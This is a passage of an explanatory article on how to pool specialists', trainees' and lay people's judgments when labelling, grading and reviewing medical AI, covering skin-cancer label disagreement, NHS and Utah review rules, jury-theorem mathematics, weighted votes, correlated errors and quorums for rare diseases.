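# Combining expert and lay judgments to oversee medical AI

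## Where human judgments enter medical AI, and who gives them

Medical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, sorting photographs of skin lesions, answering a patient's question or renewing a prescription. Developers train the software on cases that people have labelled and test it against answers that people have supplied, and a clinician often reviews its output before anyone acts on it. The people who give these judgments, or *raters*, may be specialists, other clinicians, trainees or lay people. Raters often disagree, sometimes about whether a patient has cancer, so anyone who builds or oversees such a system needs a way to combine conflicting judgments.

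*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how widely specialists can disagree. Six dermatologists assessed a skin lesion from photographs, and each listed the conditions it might be, most likely first. One listed only melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill. Four put a harmless growth first: two chose hemangioma (a knot of blood vessels), one pyogenic granuloma and one angiokeratoma. The sixth could not choose between hemangioma, melanoma and a skin tag. The example includes no diagnosis beyond these six opinions.

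Earlier studies used a points rule to turn such lists into one official answer. A condition earns one point for each first place, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. If tied conditions each earn the full points for their place, hemangioma collects 3.5 points here and melanoma 3.3. Hemangioma therefore becomes the official answer, and one AI model gets full marks even though its top three guesses omit melanoma. Stutz and colleagues instead treated the ranking as uncertain and drew many plausible versions of it. The guesses that omitted melanoma included the top condition in 70% of the draws under one statistical method and 52% under another, while those of a model that listed melanoma did so in 100% and 99%.

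A case like this raises three questions. The first is whether to ask only more dermatologists or also family doctors, students and members of the public. The second is when a *pooled* judgment, which combines independent opinions by a fixed rule, is more accurate than the best single expert in the group. That depends on how evenly matched the raters are and whether they make the same mistakes. The third is what to do when one rater sees melanoma and most of the others do not. A majority vote overrules that rater, which does no harm if the rater is wrong but could lead to the patient's death if the rater is right.

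### Labels, ratings and live checks

Human judgments enter medical AI at three points. The earliest is the *label*, the answer attached to each case in the data that developers use to train and test a model. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2020) describes the labeling of a large public collection of 33,126 skin images from 2,056 patients. Each of the 584 melanomas has a pathology report, but 31,118 of the harmless lesions, 94% of the collection, were never biopsied. The contributing clinics mostly called a lesion harmless because experts agreed that it was or because it had shown no malignant change over six months or more. Two experts then checked the images in sets of 30 that shared a diagnosis, looking for ones that did not belong. When they flagged a single image, they had spent an average of four seconds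 on the set. The team removed 2.7% of the images reviewed this way because the labels looked wrong.

A study's *reference standard* is whatever it counts as the right answer. For skin cancer this is usually a biopsy result, which is itself someone's opinion of how the tissue looks under a microscope. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which pathologists reached about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The label also depends on who gives it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, a panel of expert pathologists disagreed with the dermatologist's clinical impression in 264 of 792 cases. Mostly the dermatologist had suspected a melanoma that the panel ruled out, but in 35 cases the panel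 found a melanoma that wasn't the dermatologist's main diagnosis. These lesions were worrying enough to biopsy, so the rate of disagreement for ordinary moles is presumably much lower.

Coarser labels reduce uncertainty somewhat. When Stutz and colleagues grouped 419 skin conditions into low, medium and high risk, the labels became more certain on average, but for many images the dermatologists' lists still supported more than one risk level.

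Chatbots call for a different kind of judgment. A free-text answer has no single correct label, so raters judge the answer itself. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses for accuracy, clarity, completeness, caution and usefulness. The company turns their feedback into *rubrics*, written lists of criteria that a person or another model can use to grade an answer. A criterion that one doctor writes may be used to score thousands of answers that no doctor reads, so disagreements between doctors also affect more answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with such rubrics, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

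Finally, human judgment enters when a clinician reviews what the AI proposes for an actual patient. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses a tool named DERM to sort patients referred by their family doctors for urgent skin cancer checks. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. If the software labels it benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway. If it suspects cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a "second read" by a clinician and to drop it once they trust the local set-up. Patients with black or brown skin should keep the second read for the whole three-year trial period, because the tool has assessed fewer cancers in these groups. Stanciuc's *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients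 alone* (2026) reported that by October 2026 DERM was live across 18 NHS trusts and discharging patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist.

Utah has taken a similar approach with Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected to automate fully soon.

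Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law from November 2026 that sets out when human review of an AI's output is meaningful. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, such as one renewal in ten, would not count. Nor would checking outputs afterwards, merely confirming that the system ran, or letting outputs go ahead unless a clinician stops them. A clinician's review also would not count if a heavy caseload, a rushed schedule or missing facts kept the clinician from judging each output properly. The state may still learn from sampling how often the system errs, but sampling does not protect the patients whose renewals nobody checks.

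Even a careful reviewer may help least where the software is weakest. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) compared dermatologists' accuracy on images that AI models had classified correctly and images that the models had misclassified. The dermatologists were much less accurate on the misclassified images, and they failed to identify any of the basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, in that set. They had not copied the models' answers, but some images are hard for doctors and software alike, and a second opinion on the same image is a weak safeguard in those cases.

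### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To compare raters, or a rater with an AI tool, one needs a few measures, and the DERM figures can supply the numbers. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, puts the share of urgent skin referrals that turn out to be cancer at 6%. That share is the *prevalence*. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a rater or tool flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of healthy cases that it flags. (Many papers give *specificity* instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.) Most of the studies that NICE reviewed put DERM's sensitivity for cancer around 95% or a little higher, and two hospital trusts found a specificity of 70% to 73%. Take 95% and 70%, apply them to 1,000 referrals, and set beside them a rule that calls every lesion harmless:

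| Per 1,000 referrals | Cancer (60) | No cancer (940) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool flags the lesion | 57 | 282 |
| AI tool clears the lesion | 3 | 658 |
| "All harmless" rule flags the lesion | 0 | 0 |
| "All harmless" rule clears the lesion | 60 | 940 |

The tool gets 57 plus 658 cases right, an accuracy of 71.5%. The rule that calls everything harmless gets 940 right, an accuracy of 94%, but finds no cancer. On the images that Rotemberg and colleagues collected, of which under 2% show melanomas, the same rule would be right 98.2% of the time.

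*Balanced accuracy* corrects this by averaging the accuracy on each class, so that the 60 patients with cancer count as much as the 940 without. The tool then scores 82.5% (the average of 95% and 70%), and the empty rule scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin. However, the formula fixes how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm, and no doctor or patient chose that weighting.

Some of the evidence is also less favourable to the tool than the table is. Another study that NICE considered found a specificity of only 45% for DERM, against 77% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person. At 45%, the false alarms in the table would rise from 282 to 517. But a single dermatologist supplied the reference standard for every lesion in that study without a biopsy, so the committee worried about bias. If that dermatologist wrongly called a lesion harmless, the study would count a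 correct alarm as a false one.

### What each kind of rater can judge

Training matters a great deal in diagnosis. The ASCO Post's *Expert dermatologists outperform AI foundation models in real world skin cancer diagnosis* summarises a study in which 652 physicians worked through standardised cases with photographs and patient histories. A recent AI model did better than the less experienced clinicians but worse than the expert dermatologists. The value of having a doctor check a diagnosis can therefore vary with the doctor's expertise, and some doctors' checks might make the result worse.

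Trainees and other less specialised staff can still do useful parts of the work. At the New York clinic that contributed to Rotemberg and colleagues' collection, medical students picked the clearest photograph of each lesion, while the diagnoses came from pathology reports. Experiments are needed to show whether students, in large enough numbers, can also diagnose.

Judging whether a chatbot's advice is safe takes broader competence. The rater has to notice omissions, such as a missing warning to go to hospital tonight, and a specialist in one organ may not be the best person to spot them. OpenAI draws its physicians from 26 specialties and 60 countries, and the faults they look for include failure to adapt an answer to local healthcare.

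Lay people are poorly placed to judge whether medical advice is correct. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 non-experts rated answers from either doctors on an online health platform or a language model, and could not reliably tell the two apart. AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate got ratings similar to those of the doctors' answers. A high rating from lay people therefore shows that an answer is persuasive, but the answer may still be wrong.

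A physician can only guess whether a patient will understand an answer, but the patient can say what they took it to mean and what they would do next. Patients also know their own priorities, which vary. In interviews available to NICE, 21 people who had been offered an assessment with DERM were highly satisfied, particularly with the speed. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination and were uneasy about AI discharging people without a professional's review, because a missed skin cancer can be fatal. The interview sample was small, but neither group was making a medical error that a dermatologist could correct.

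### Questions with a checkable answer and questions of value

A biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show, though imperfectly, whether a lesion is a melanoma, so researchers can measure whether a pool of raters did better than its best member. But how many needless biopsies are worth doing to catch one more melanoma is a value judgment, and no test can show that one rater's answer was right. "The most accurate rater" therefore has no meaning for that question, and a vote records only which preferences were more common among the people asked.

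Live checks mix the two. At the two trusts mentioned above, clinicians doing the second read overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. A separate analysis estimated that a second read raises sensitivity from about 95% to 98%. Applied to the table, these figures imply that a second read finds roughly two more cancers per 1,000 referrals and keeps some 260 to 330 more people on the urgent pathway. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different evaluations. Even if it were exact, doctors who accepted it could still disagree about whether to keep the second read, and the patients waiting for urgent appointments might have their own view.

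Ratings of chatbot answers depend more on value judgments than the answers' medical content suggests. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort HealthBench's grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, where a normative criterion asks whether an answer is good or appropriate in some respect. By majority vote, the models classed about 70% of the criteria as normative. They agreed only moderately, so the exact share means little, but the result still suggests that HealthBench tests more than medical fact. For example, whether an answer about a headache is "appropriately cautious" depends partly on how likely the headache is to be an emergency, which can be checked, and partly on how much unnecessary alarm the rater will tolerate.

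The available evidence may also not be enough to answer a checkable question. Stutz and colleagues showed some of their most disputed images to two experienced dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to raters' mistakes. A hundred more opinions on the same photograph of such a lesion would mostly measure the ambiguity more precisely, and a biopsy would be more informative. Dermatologists can estimate how likely melanoma is, but the patient and the health service that pays for the biopsy have as good a claim as dermatologists to be asked what likelihood justifies it.

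## Theory: when a group beats its best member

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is the oldest result on pooling judgments about questions with a checkable answer. An odd number of raters each choose between two answers, such as "melanoma" and "harmless", and the majority's answer wins. If the raters err independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority is right more often than any single rater, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

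Adding two raters to a group can change its majority decision only if a single vote decided it. The new raters correct the decision if the majority was wrong and both of them are right, and make it wrong if the majority was right and both of them are wrong. A correction is more likely than a new error whenever raters are right more than half the time.

Adding raters raises a group's accuracy quickly when each rater is accurate. Three raters at 80% accuracy reach 89.6% together, and Grofman, Owen and Feld note in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983) that thirteen of them exceed 99%. Less accurate raters need larger groups, and it takes nine at 70% to match one expert at 90%.

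The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. Nine raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority in only 27% of cases. A dermatologist is right far more than half the time across all lesions but may be right less than half the time on a deceptive kind, such as the basal cell carcinomas that AI models and dermatologists both got wrong. A bigger panel of similar doctors would presumably do no better on those.

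The theorem requires raters to be independent in the sense that, for a given true diagnosis, one doctor's mistake does not make another's more likely. Two accurate doctors can meet this condition and still agree on most cases, because both are usually right. Condorcet also assumed that the two possible answers are equally likely at the outset and that raters are equally accurate on both. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* shows that when these assumptions do not hold, the best threshold is often not half the votes.

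Differences in skill matter less in a large group. Grofman and colleagues report that even when members differ in skill, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, provided the members' average chance of being right is above one half. But medical panels are usually small, and in a small panel with unequal skills, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member.

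### Three raters of unequal skill

Take three independent raters with accuracies a, b and c. The majority is right when at least two of them are, which gives:

majority accuracy = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

With a specialist at 90% and two trainees at 70%, the vote's accuracy is 0.63 + 0.63 + 0.49 − 0.882 = 0.868, which is worse than the specialist alone. With a more even group at 80%, 75% and 75%, it is 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.5625 − 0.90 = 0.8625, about six percentage points better than the best member.

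The vote differs from the best rater's answer only when both other raters disagree with that answer. In 1,000 cases, the specialist is wrong in 100, and both trainees are right in 49 of those, so the vote corrects 49 mistakes. The specialist is right in the other 900, but both trainees are wrong in 81 of those, so the vote introduces 81 mistakes. In the more even group, the vote corrects about 112 mistakes and introduces 50. In general, adding the votes of two raters with 70% accuracy improves on a third rater only if the third is below about 84.5%, while adding two with 75% accuracy improves on anyone below 90%. Researchers have found that having similar skill levels matters for groups of real doctors too.

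A larger group also tends to have a stronger best member to beat. If raters are drawn at random from a population, the best of four will on average be at the 80th percentile of skill, and the best of nineteen at the 95th. But a hospital rarely knows for certain who its best reader is. If it picks whoever scored highest on a short test, that score was probably partly luck, and the reader will tend to do less well afterwards. So a group's vote may be more accurate than the reader the hospital would have chosen, even when it is less accurate than the true best member.

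### Weighting votes by skill

A simple majority vote ignores the difference in accuracy between the specialist and the trainees. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the best way to use that difference. The calculation starts with even odds that a lesion is melanoma. A rater with accuracy p says "melanoma" with probability p if the lesion is melanoma and 1 − p if it is harmless, so that verdict multiplies the odds of melanoma by p/(1 − p). A verdict of "harmless" divides the odds by the same number. If the raters are independent, the final odds are the product of all these factors.

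Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each rater then has a vote of size

weight = log(p/(1 − p))

which counts as positive for melanoma and negative for harmless, and the sign of the total gives the more probable diagnosis. Under these assumptions no other rule is right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, presented the same weights, which Shapley had derived in 1979.

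With natural logarithms, a rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of 0, one at 70% gets 0.85 and one at 90% gets 2.20. Two trainees at 70% who agree have a combined weight of 1.69, too little to outvote the expert at 90%, but three have 2.54, which is enough. If there are only two trainees and both disagree with the expert, the expert is right 62% of the time. If there are three and all disagree with the expert, the trainees are right 59% of the time. The weighted rule for the group of four is to follow the expert unless all three trainees disagree. This rule is right in 91% of cases, one percentage point more than the expert alone.

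The gain can be larger when there is more than one expert. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three other people who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either expert alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The three help even though each is only slightly better than a coin flip, because their votes affect the result only when the experts disagree.

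A small change in skill can also change the best rule entirely. If three members are 55%, 60% and 70% accurate, the two weaker members have less combined weight than the third, so the best rule is to follow the third and ignore the others. If the weakest member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority. The weights shift only a little. Each depends only on that person's accuracy, so a screening service could in principle calculate a reader's weight once and use it in any panel.

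If one answer is more likely than the other to begin with, the rule adds the log of the starting odds to the sum as another vote. In England, 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so that vote is −2.75, which outweighs the expert's vote for cancer. The rule is then as accurate as possible, but it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

### When raters make the same mistakes

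Multiplying the odds treats every verdict as independent evidence, which doctors who trained in the same way and look at the same blurred photograph don't provide. If one mistakes a pale melanoma for a hemangioma, the others may well do so too, so their agreement adds little information.

The cost is easiest to calculate for numerical judgments, such as estimates of the probability of cancer. Suppose n raters make errors of equal variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent raters it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters to which the group is equivalent:

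m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of equivalence. With any fixed positive correlation, m can never exceed 1/r, however many raters one adds:

| Raters averaged | Worth at r = 0.05 | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
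| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

At r = 0.2, a hundred raters give about as much information as five independent raters, and the last eighty add the equivalent of less than one. Even at r = 0.05, a correlation that would be hard to detect in a small study, a hundred raters are equivalent to only about seventeen independent ones.

The value of r in medicine is less clear. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts' judgments, and conclude from figures like these that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But accurate doctors' judgments correlate partly because they are accurate, so using 0.76 in the formula as the correlation between errors would overstate how redundant the experts are.

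Broomell and Budescu also modeled where such correlations come from. In their model, each expert forms a weighted average of the available cues, such as test results, and adds some random error. The correlation between experts rises when the cues are more correlated, when there are more cues, and when experts weight them alike. The correlation between cues plays a central role, and a hospital cannot remove it by training its experts. Low correlation between experts isn't always a good sign, because random error also lowers it, as when a careless reader disagrees with colleagues more often.

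For yes-or-no votes, the formula is only a rough guide, because the pattern of the errors matters as well as their correlation. Imagine raters who are right 70% of the time overall, but 80% of the time on four-fifths of cases and only 30% of the time on the rest, which are deceptive. The correlation between whether one rater is right and whether another is right is then about 0.19. If their errors were independent over all cases, five such raters would reach 84% and nine would reach 90%. Here nine reach only 80%, and more raters don't help, because a large majority gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong. If the deceptive cases include the dangerous melanomas, a large panel will miss them more consistently, and its near-unanimity could reassure a doctor who had doubts.

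### Why a mixed group can be worth some loss of skill

Since similar raters add so little, a group can benefit from including different ones even if they are less accurate. Suppose ten specialists make errors that each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5. The error variance of their average is 0.55. Replacing five of them with family doctors whose error variance is 20% higher lowers this to 0.38, a 30% reduction, if the family doctors' errors correlate at 0.5 with one another but at only 0.1 with the specialists'. With these correlations, the mixed group remains better until the family doctors' error variance is more than twice the specialists'.

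The result depends on the correlation of 0.1 between the family doctors' errors and the specialists'. If that correlation were 0.5 as well, the mixed group's error variance would be 0.60, higher than that of ten specialists. A different job title doesn't show that someone makes different mistakes. A student who learned from the same atlas as the specialist might share the specialist's blind spots and have others, while a nurse who has seen the patient could notice something that photographs don't show. One has to measure the correlation, which takes many cases for rare diseases.

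Broomell and Budescu describe Hogarth's finding that adding experts who lower the average correlation within a group can be more valuable than adding the most accurate experts available. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that diversity trades off linearly against individual accuracy in large forecasting groups, so a somewhat less accurate forecaster can be worth including if they differ enough from the others.

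Mixed groups also need different weights. Suppose fifty students, each right 70% of the time, and one specialist, right 90% of the time, look at a lesion. With the log-odds weights above, fifty unanimous students would carry a total weight of 42 against the specialist's 2.2, because the rule treats their votes as fifty separate pieces of evidence. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing such a group into blocs, with correlated raters inside each bloc and little correlation between blocs, then finding the best rule within each bloc and weighting its verdict by the bloc's accuracy. If the students' majority is right 80% of the time, their bloc gets a weight of 1.39, which is less than the specialist's. To outvote the specialist, the students would need support from another group with different errors.

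### Estimating who is good

All these weights require an estimate of each rater's accuracy. The most direct way to get one is to include cases with a known answer, such as biopsied lesions, among the cases that raters judge. Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, for instance, used raters' performance in training when pooling their labels for skin lesions (*Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*).

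Weights based on short tests are unreliable. A rater whose true accuracy is 80% will score anywhere from about 14 to 18 out of 20 by chance alone, so the test can't reliably distinguish them from a rater whose true accuracy is 75%. A rater who gets ten out of ten test cases right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which the formula turns into an infinite weight, and they overrule everyone else.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) describes a correction based on a prior assumption about how raters' accuracy varies. If every level of accuracy is assumed equally likely, the correction adds one right and one wrong answer to each rater's score. A rater who scores ten out of ten then gets a weight of log(11/1), or 2.40, and one who scores nine out of ten gets 1.61, compared with 2.20 without the correction. In simulations of five raters whose accuracies varied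 this widely, the uncorrected weights needed about 60 test questions per rater to beat a cruder rule that weights each rater by how far their score is above one half. The corrected weights did better than both throughout. Real doctors vary less than these simulated raters, some of whom were worse than chance, so a hospital with little test data might lose little by weighting its doctors equally.

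Even a long test may contain too few cancers to show who is good at finding them. At 6% prevalence, a hundred ordinary referrals contain only about six. Test organisers can add more cancers, but raters may then look for cancer more readily than they would in a clinic. Biopsied lesions also tend to look more worrying than ordinary ones.

When nobody knows the right answers, raters' agreement with one another still provides some information. Grofman and colleagues report that if raters are independent, those who agree with the majority more often are also more accurate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a fuller method for patient records where the true answer is unavailable. The method starts with a provisional answer for each case, which may be the share of votes for each diagnosis. It then uses those answers to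 estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error, and uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each diagnosis in each case. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

Unlike a single accuracy score, the method can distinguish a rater who calls too many lesions melanoma from one who misses too many melanomas, and give more weight to the second rater's "melanoma" than to the first's. But its estimates can depend on where it starts, and the usual version assumes that raters err independently once the true diagnosis is fixed.

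That assumption does the most damage when a majority shares an error. Suppose that five of seven dermatologists have learned to read a certain type of pale melanoma as a hemangioma, while the other two recognise it. Because the five consistently agree, the method can rate them as accurate and the other two as prone to false alarms. It then gives the two even less weight on the next such lesion. More cases of this kind make the wrong ratings appear more certain. No one can detect the mistake from the labels alone, because they would look the same if the five were right and the two were wrong.

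### When the popular answer is wrong but people know something

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to overrule some mistaken majorities without already knowing the correct answer. They ask each person what the answer is and what share of other people will give each answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

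One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be in the minority. Because both groups predict many yes votes, the actual share of yes votes is lower than the average prediction. This makes "no" surprisingly popular, and it is the correct answer. Weighting people by confidence doesn't help here, since the two sides are about equally confident.

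The proof compares two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and one where it is not. Suppose that, when asked whether it is, 90% of people would say yes in the first world and 60% in the second. Someone who knows these figures but isn't sure which world is real will predict that between 60% and 90% of people say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% do, and the correct answer, no, gets more votes than predicted. In general, the correct answer gets more votes in the world where it is correct than in the other, so people who are unsure which world is real will underestimate its support.

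Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on dermatologists as well as on questions about capitals, trivia and art prices. Twenty-five dermatologists, with an average of ten and a half years' experience, judged photographs from a set of 80 biopsied lesions. For each lesion they gave a diagnosis, stated their confidence and predicted how other dermatologists' diagnoses would split. The rule agreed with the biopsies better than a majority vote or either of two methods based on confidence. Across all 490 questions in the studies, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, but that figure includes 150 questions about state capitals, on which it did especially well. The lesion test was small, and half its lesions were malignant, a much higher proportion than in a clinic where 6% of referrals are cancer.

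The art study may be more relevant to rare diseases. People tended to say that a work was not worth more than $30,000, partly because they knew that few works are. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional said yes 30% of the time, but a majority of the professionals said yes only 10% of the time. Each person had already allowed for the rarity of expensive works, and the vote counted that shared assumption once for every person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this bias by accepting "expensive" with only about a quarter of the votes. A vote among dermatologists could be biased in the same way if each of them allows for the rarity of melanoma.

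The rule works only if some respondents have the right evidence. If every dermatologist on the panel misses a pale melanoma, nobody votes for melanoma and the rule cannot select it. The rule also needs good predictions of how others will vote, and its proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents. Suppose two doctors in ten call a lesion melanoma out of excessive caution and expect 20% of colleagues to agree, while the other eight expect 5%. The average prediction is 8%, so melanoma is surprisingly popular at 20%, although the two doctors noticed nothing that the others missed. A panel of six, like the one that split over the lesion described by Stutz and colleagues, is too small for a reliable comparison of predictions with votes.

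### Feedback that has no right answer

Developers could use any of these methods to combine doctors' verdicts on whether a chatbot stated a drug dose correctly. It is doubtful that the methods suit the more evaluative criteria in rubrics. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no correct choice exists, one could define it as what the majority of an infinitely large electorate would choose. An "accurate" rater is then one with typical preferences. If developers apply Dawid and Skene's method to ratings of whether an answer is appropriately cautious, it will treat a patient who wants more warnings than most people do as an unreliable rater and reduce that patient's influence.

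## Theory: how many votes should raise the alarm in a rare disease

Condorcet's theorem describes each rater by a single accuracy, which doesn't distinguish missing a disease from raising a false alarm. A rater may be far more prone to one error than the other.

A rater might flag 40% of serious cases and 5% of harmless ones. If 50 of 10,000 cases are serious, this rater finds 20 of them and raises about 498 false alarms among the other 9,950, so 94.7% of the answers are right. A large enough group of such raters that decides by majority will miss every serious case, because on an average serious case 60% of them say "harmless". Condorcet's theorem, applied to the 94.7% figure, nevertheless predicts that a large group will almost never be wrong. The group's accuracy approaches 99.5%, the same as that of a rule that calls everything harmless.

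### Where the quorum has to lie

A *quorum* is the number or share of positive votes needed to flag a case. In *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, Marshall, Kurvers, Krause and Wolf give the condition under which a growing group makes fewer errors of both kinds:

false positive rate < quorum < sensitivity

Both rates are for an individual rater. In a large group, about 40% of raters will flag a serious case and about 5% will flag a harmless one, so the group can distinguish the two with any quorum between those percentages. With a higher quorum, the group misses nearly all serious cases, and with a lower one, it flags nearly every case.

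A majority vote meets the condition only if raters flag more than half of the serious cases and fewer than half of the harmless ones. Radiologists reading mammograms can do this. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015), 101 radiologists flagged an average of 76% of cancers and 34% of healthy cases. A majority vote worked for them, but the number of votes required could also be adjusted. Groups of five could find 86% of cancers with about as many false alarms as one radiologist, or keep the average radiologist's sensitivity and cut the false positive rate to 23%.

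Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, had already derived the best rule for a committee of any given size from its members' error rates, the prevalence and the seriousness of the two errors. They treated the error rates as fixed. Marshall and colleagues let raters adapt, and concluded that the quorum should usually be lower when the disease is rarer or false alarms are more serious. Raters who know that a disease is rare demand stronger evidence before they flag it. Their sensitivity can then fall below one half, and the group has to act on fewer votes to make up for their caution. In one simulation, where a false alarm was ten times as serious as a miss, the ideal rater flagged only about 17% of positive cases, and the group did well with a quorum of 3.5%.

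### Fifteen raters and fifty serious cases

The condition applies to large groups, but for small ones the binomial distribution gives exact figures. Suppose fifteen independent raters, each with the 40% sensitivity and 5% false positive rate above, judge the 10,000 cases. The last column of the table shows the number of extra false alarms per extra serious case found when the quorum is lowered by one vote to the number in that row.

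| Votes needed | Serious cases found (of 50) | False alarms (of 9,950) | Extra false alarms per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 10.7 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 7 | 19.5 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| 6 | 29.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 39.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 45.5 | 54 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 360 | 96 |
| 2 | 49.7 | 1,701 | 1,222 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 5,340 | 15,480 |

A majority vote finds about 11 serious cases, roughly half as many as a single rater. A quorum of four finds about 45, more than twice as many as the single rater, with about a ninth of the false alarms. Any quorum from three to six finds more serious cases than the single rater and produces fewer false alarms. A quorum of one also satisfies the condition, since one vote in fifteen is 6.7%, but in a group this small it produces more than ten times the single rater's false alarms.

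### From the cost of a miss to a number of votes

Bayes' rule shows which of these quorums is best. Before anyone votes, the odds that a case is serious are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A positive vote is 0.40/0.05 = 8 times as likely for a serious case as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds by 8. A negative vote multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. After k positive votes out of fifteen:

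odds that the case is serious = (1/199) × 8^k × 0.63^(15 − k)

Three positive votes give odds of about 1 to 96, or a probability of 1%. Four give 1 to 7.6, or 12%, and five give 1.7 to 1, or 62%.

If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the group should flag a case whenever the odds that it is serious exceed 1 to R. A quorum of four is therefore best if R is between 7.6 and 96. Below that range the quorum should be five, and above it three, until R reaches 1,222. These limits match the numbers in the table's last column because lowering the quorum is worthwhile as long as each extra case found outweighs the extra false alarms. Majority vote would be the best rule only if a false alarm were at least 267 times as bad as a missed serious case.

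Few doctors could say offhand how many false alarms equal one miss, but they may know at what risk they would order a biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. This doctor acts at a risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the example, this doctor should choose a quorum of four. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more. For him, a miss is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so the quorum should be five.

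The same method gives a score for comparing rules, the *net benefit*, which is the number of true alarms minus 1/R times the number of false alarms (the papers also divide the result by the number of patients). At a ratio of nine, the quorum of four scores 39.4, the quorum of five 38.5 and the majority 10.7. The single rater scores −35, worse than flagging nobody. A quorum that is off by one vote therefore loses little benefit here, but requiring a majority instead of four votes loses most of it.

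The number of votes needed also depends on prevalence. If the disease were ten times rarer and the raters behaved as before, all the limits would be ten times higher, and the doctor with the 10% threshold would need five votes instead of four. But the raters might also become more cautious, which would lower the quorum again. The net effect depends on how much they adapt. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that both experts and novices adjusted to a new prevalence only when they received feedback.

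### When people dispute the costs

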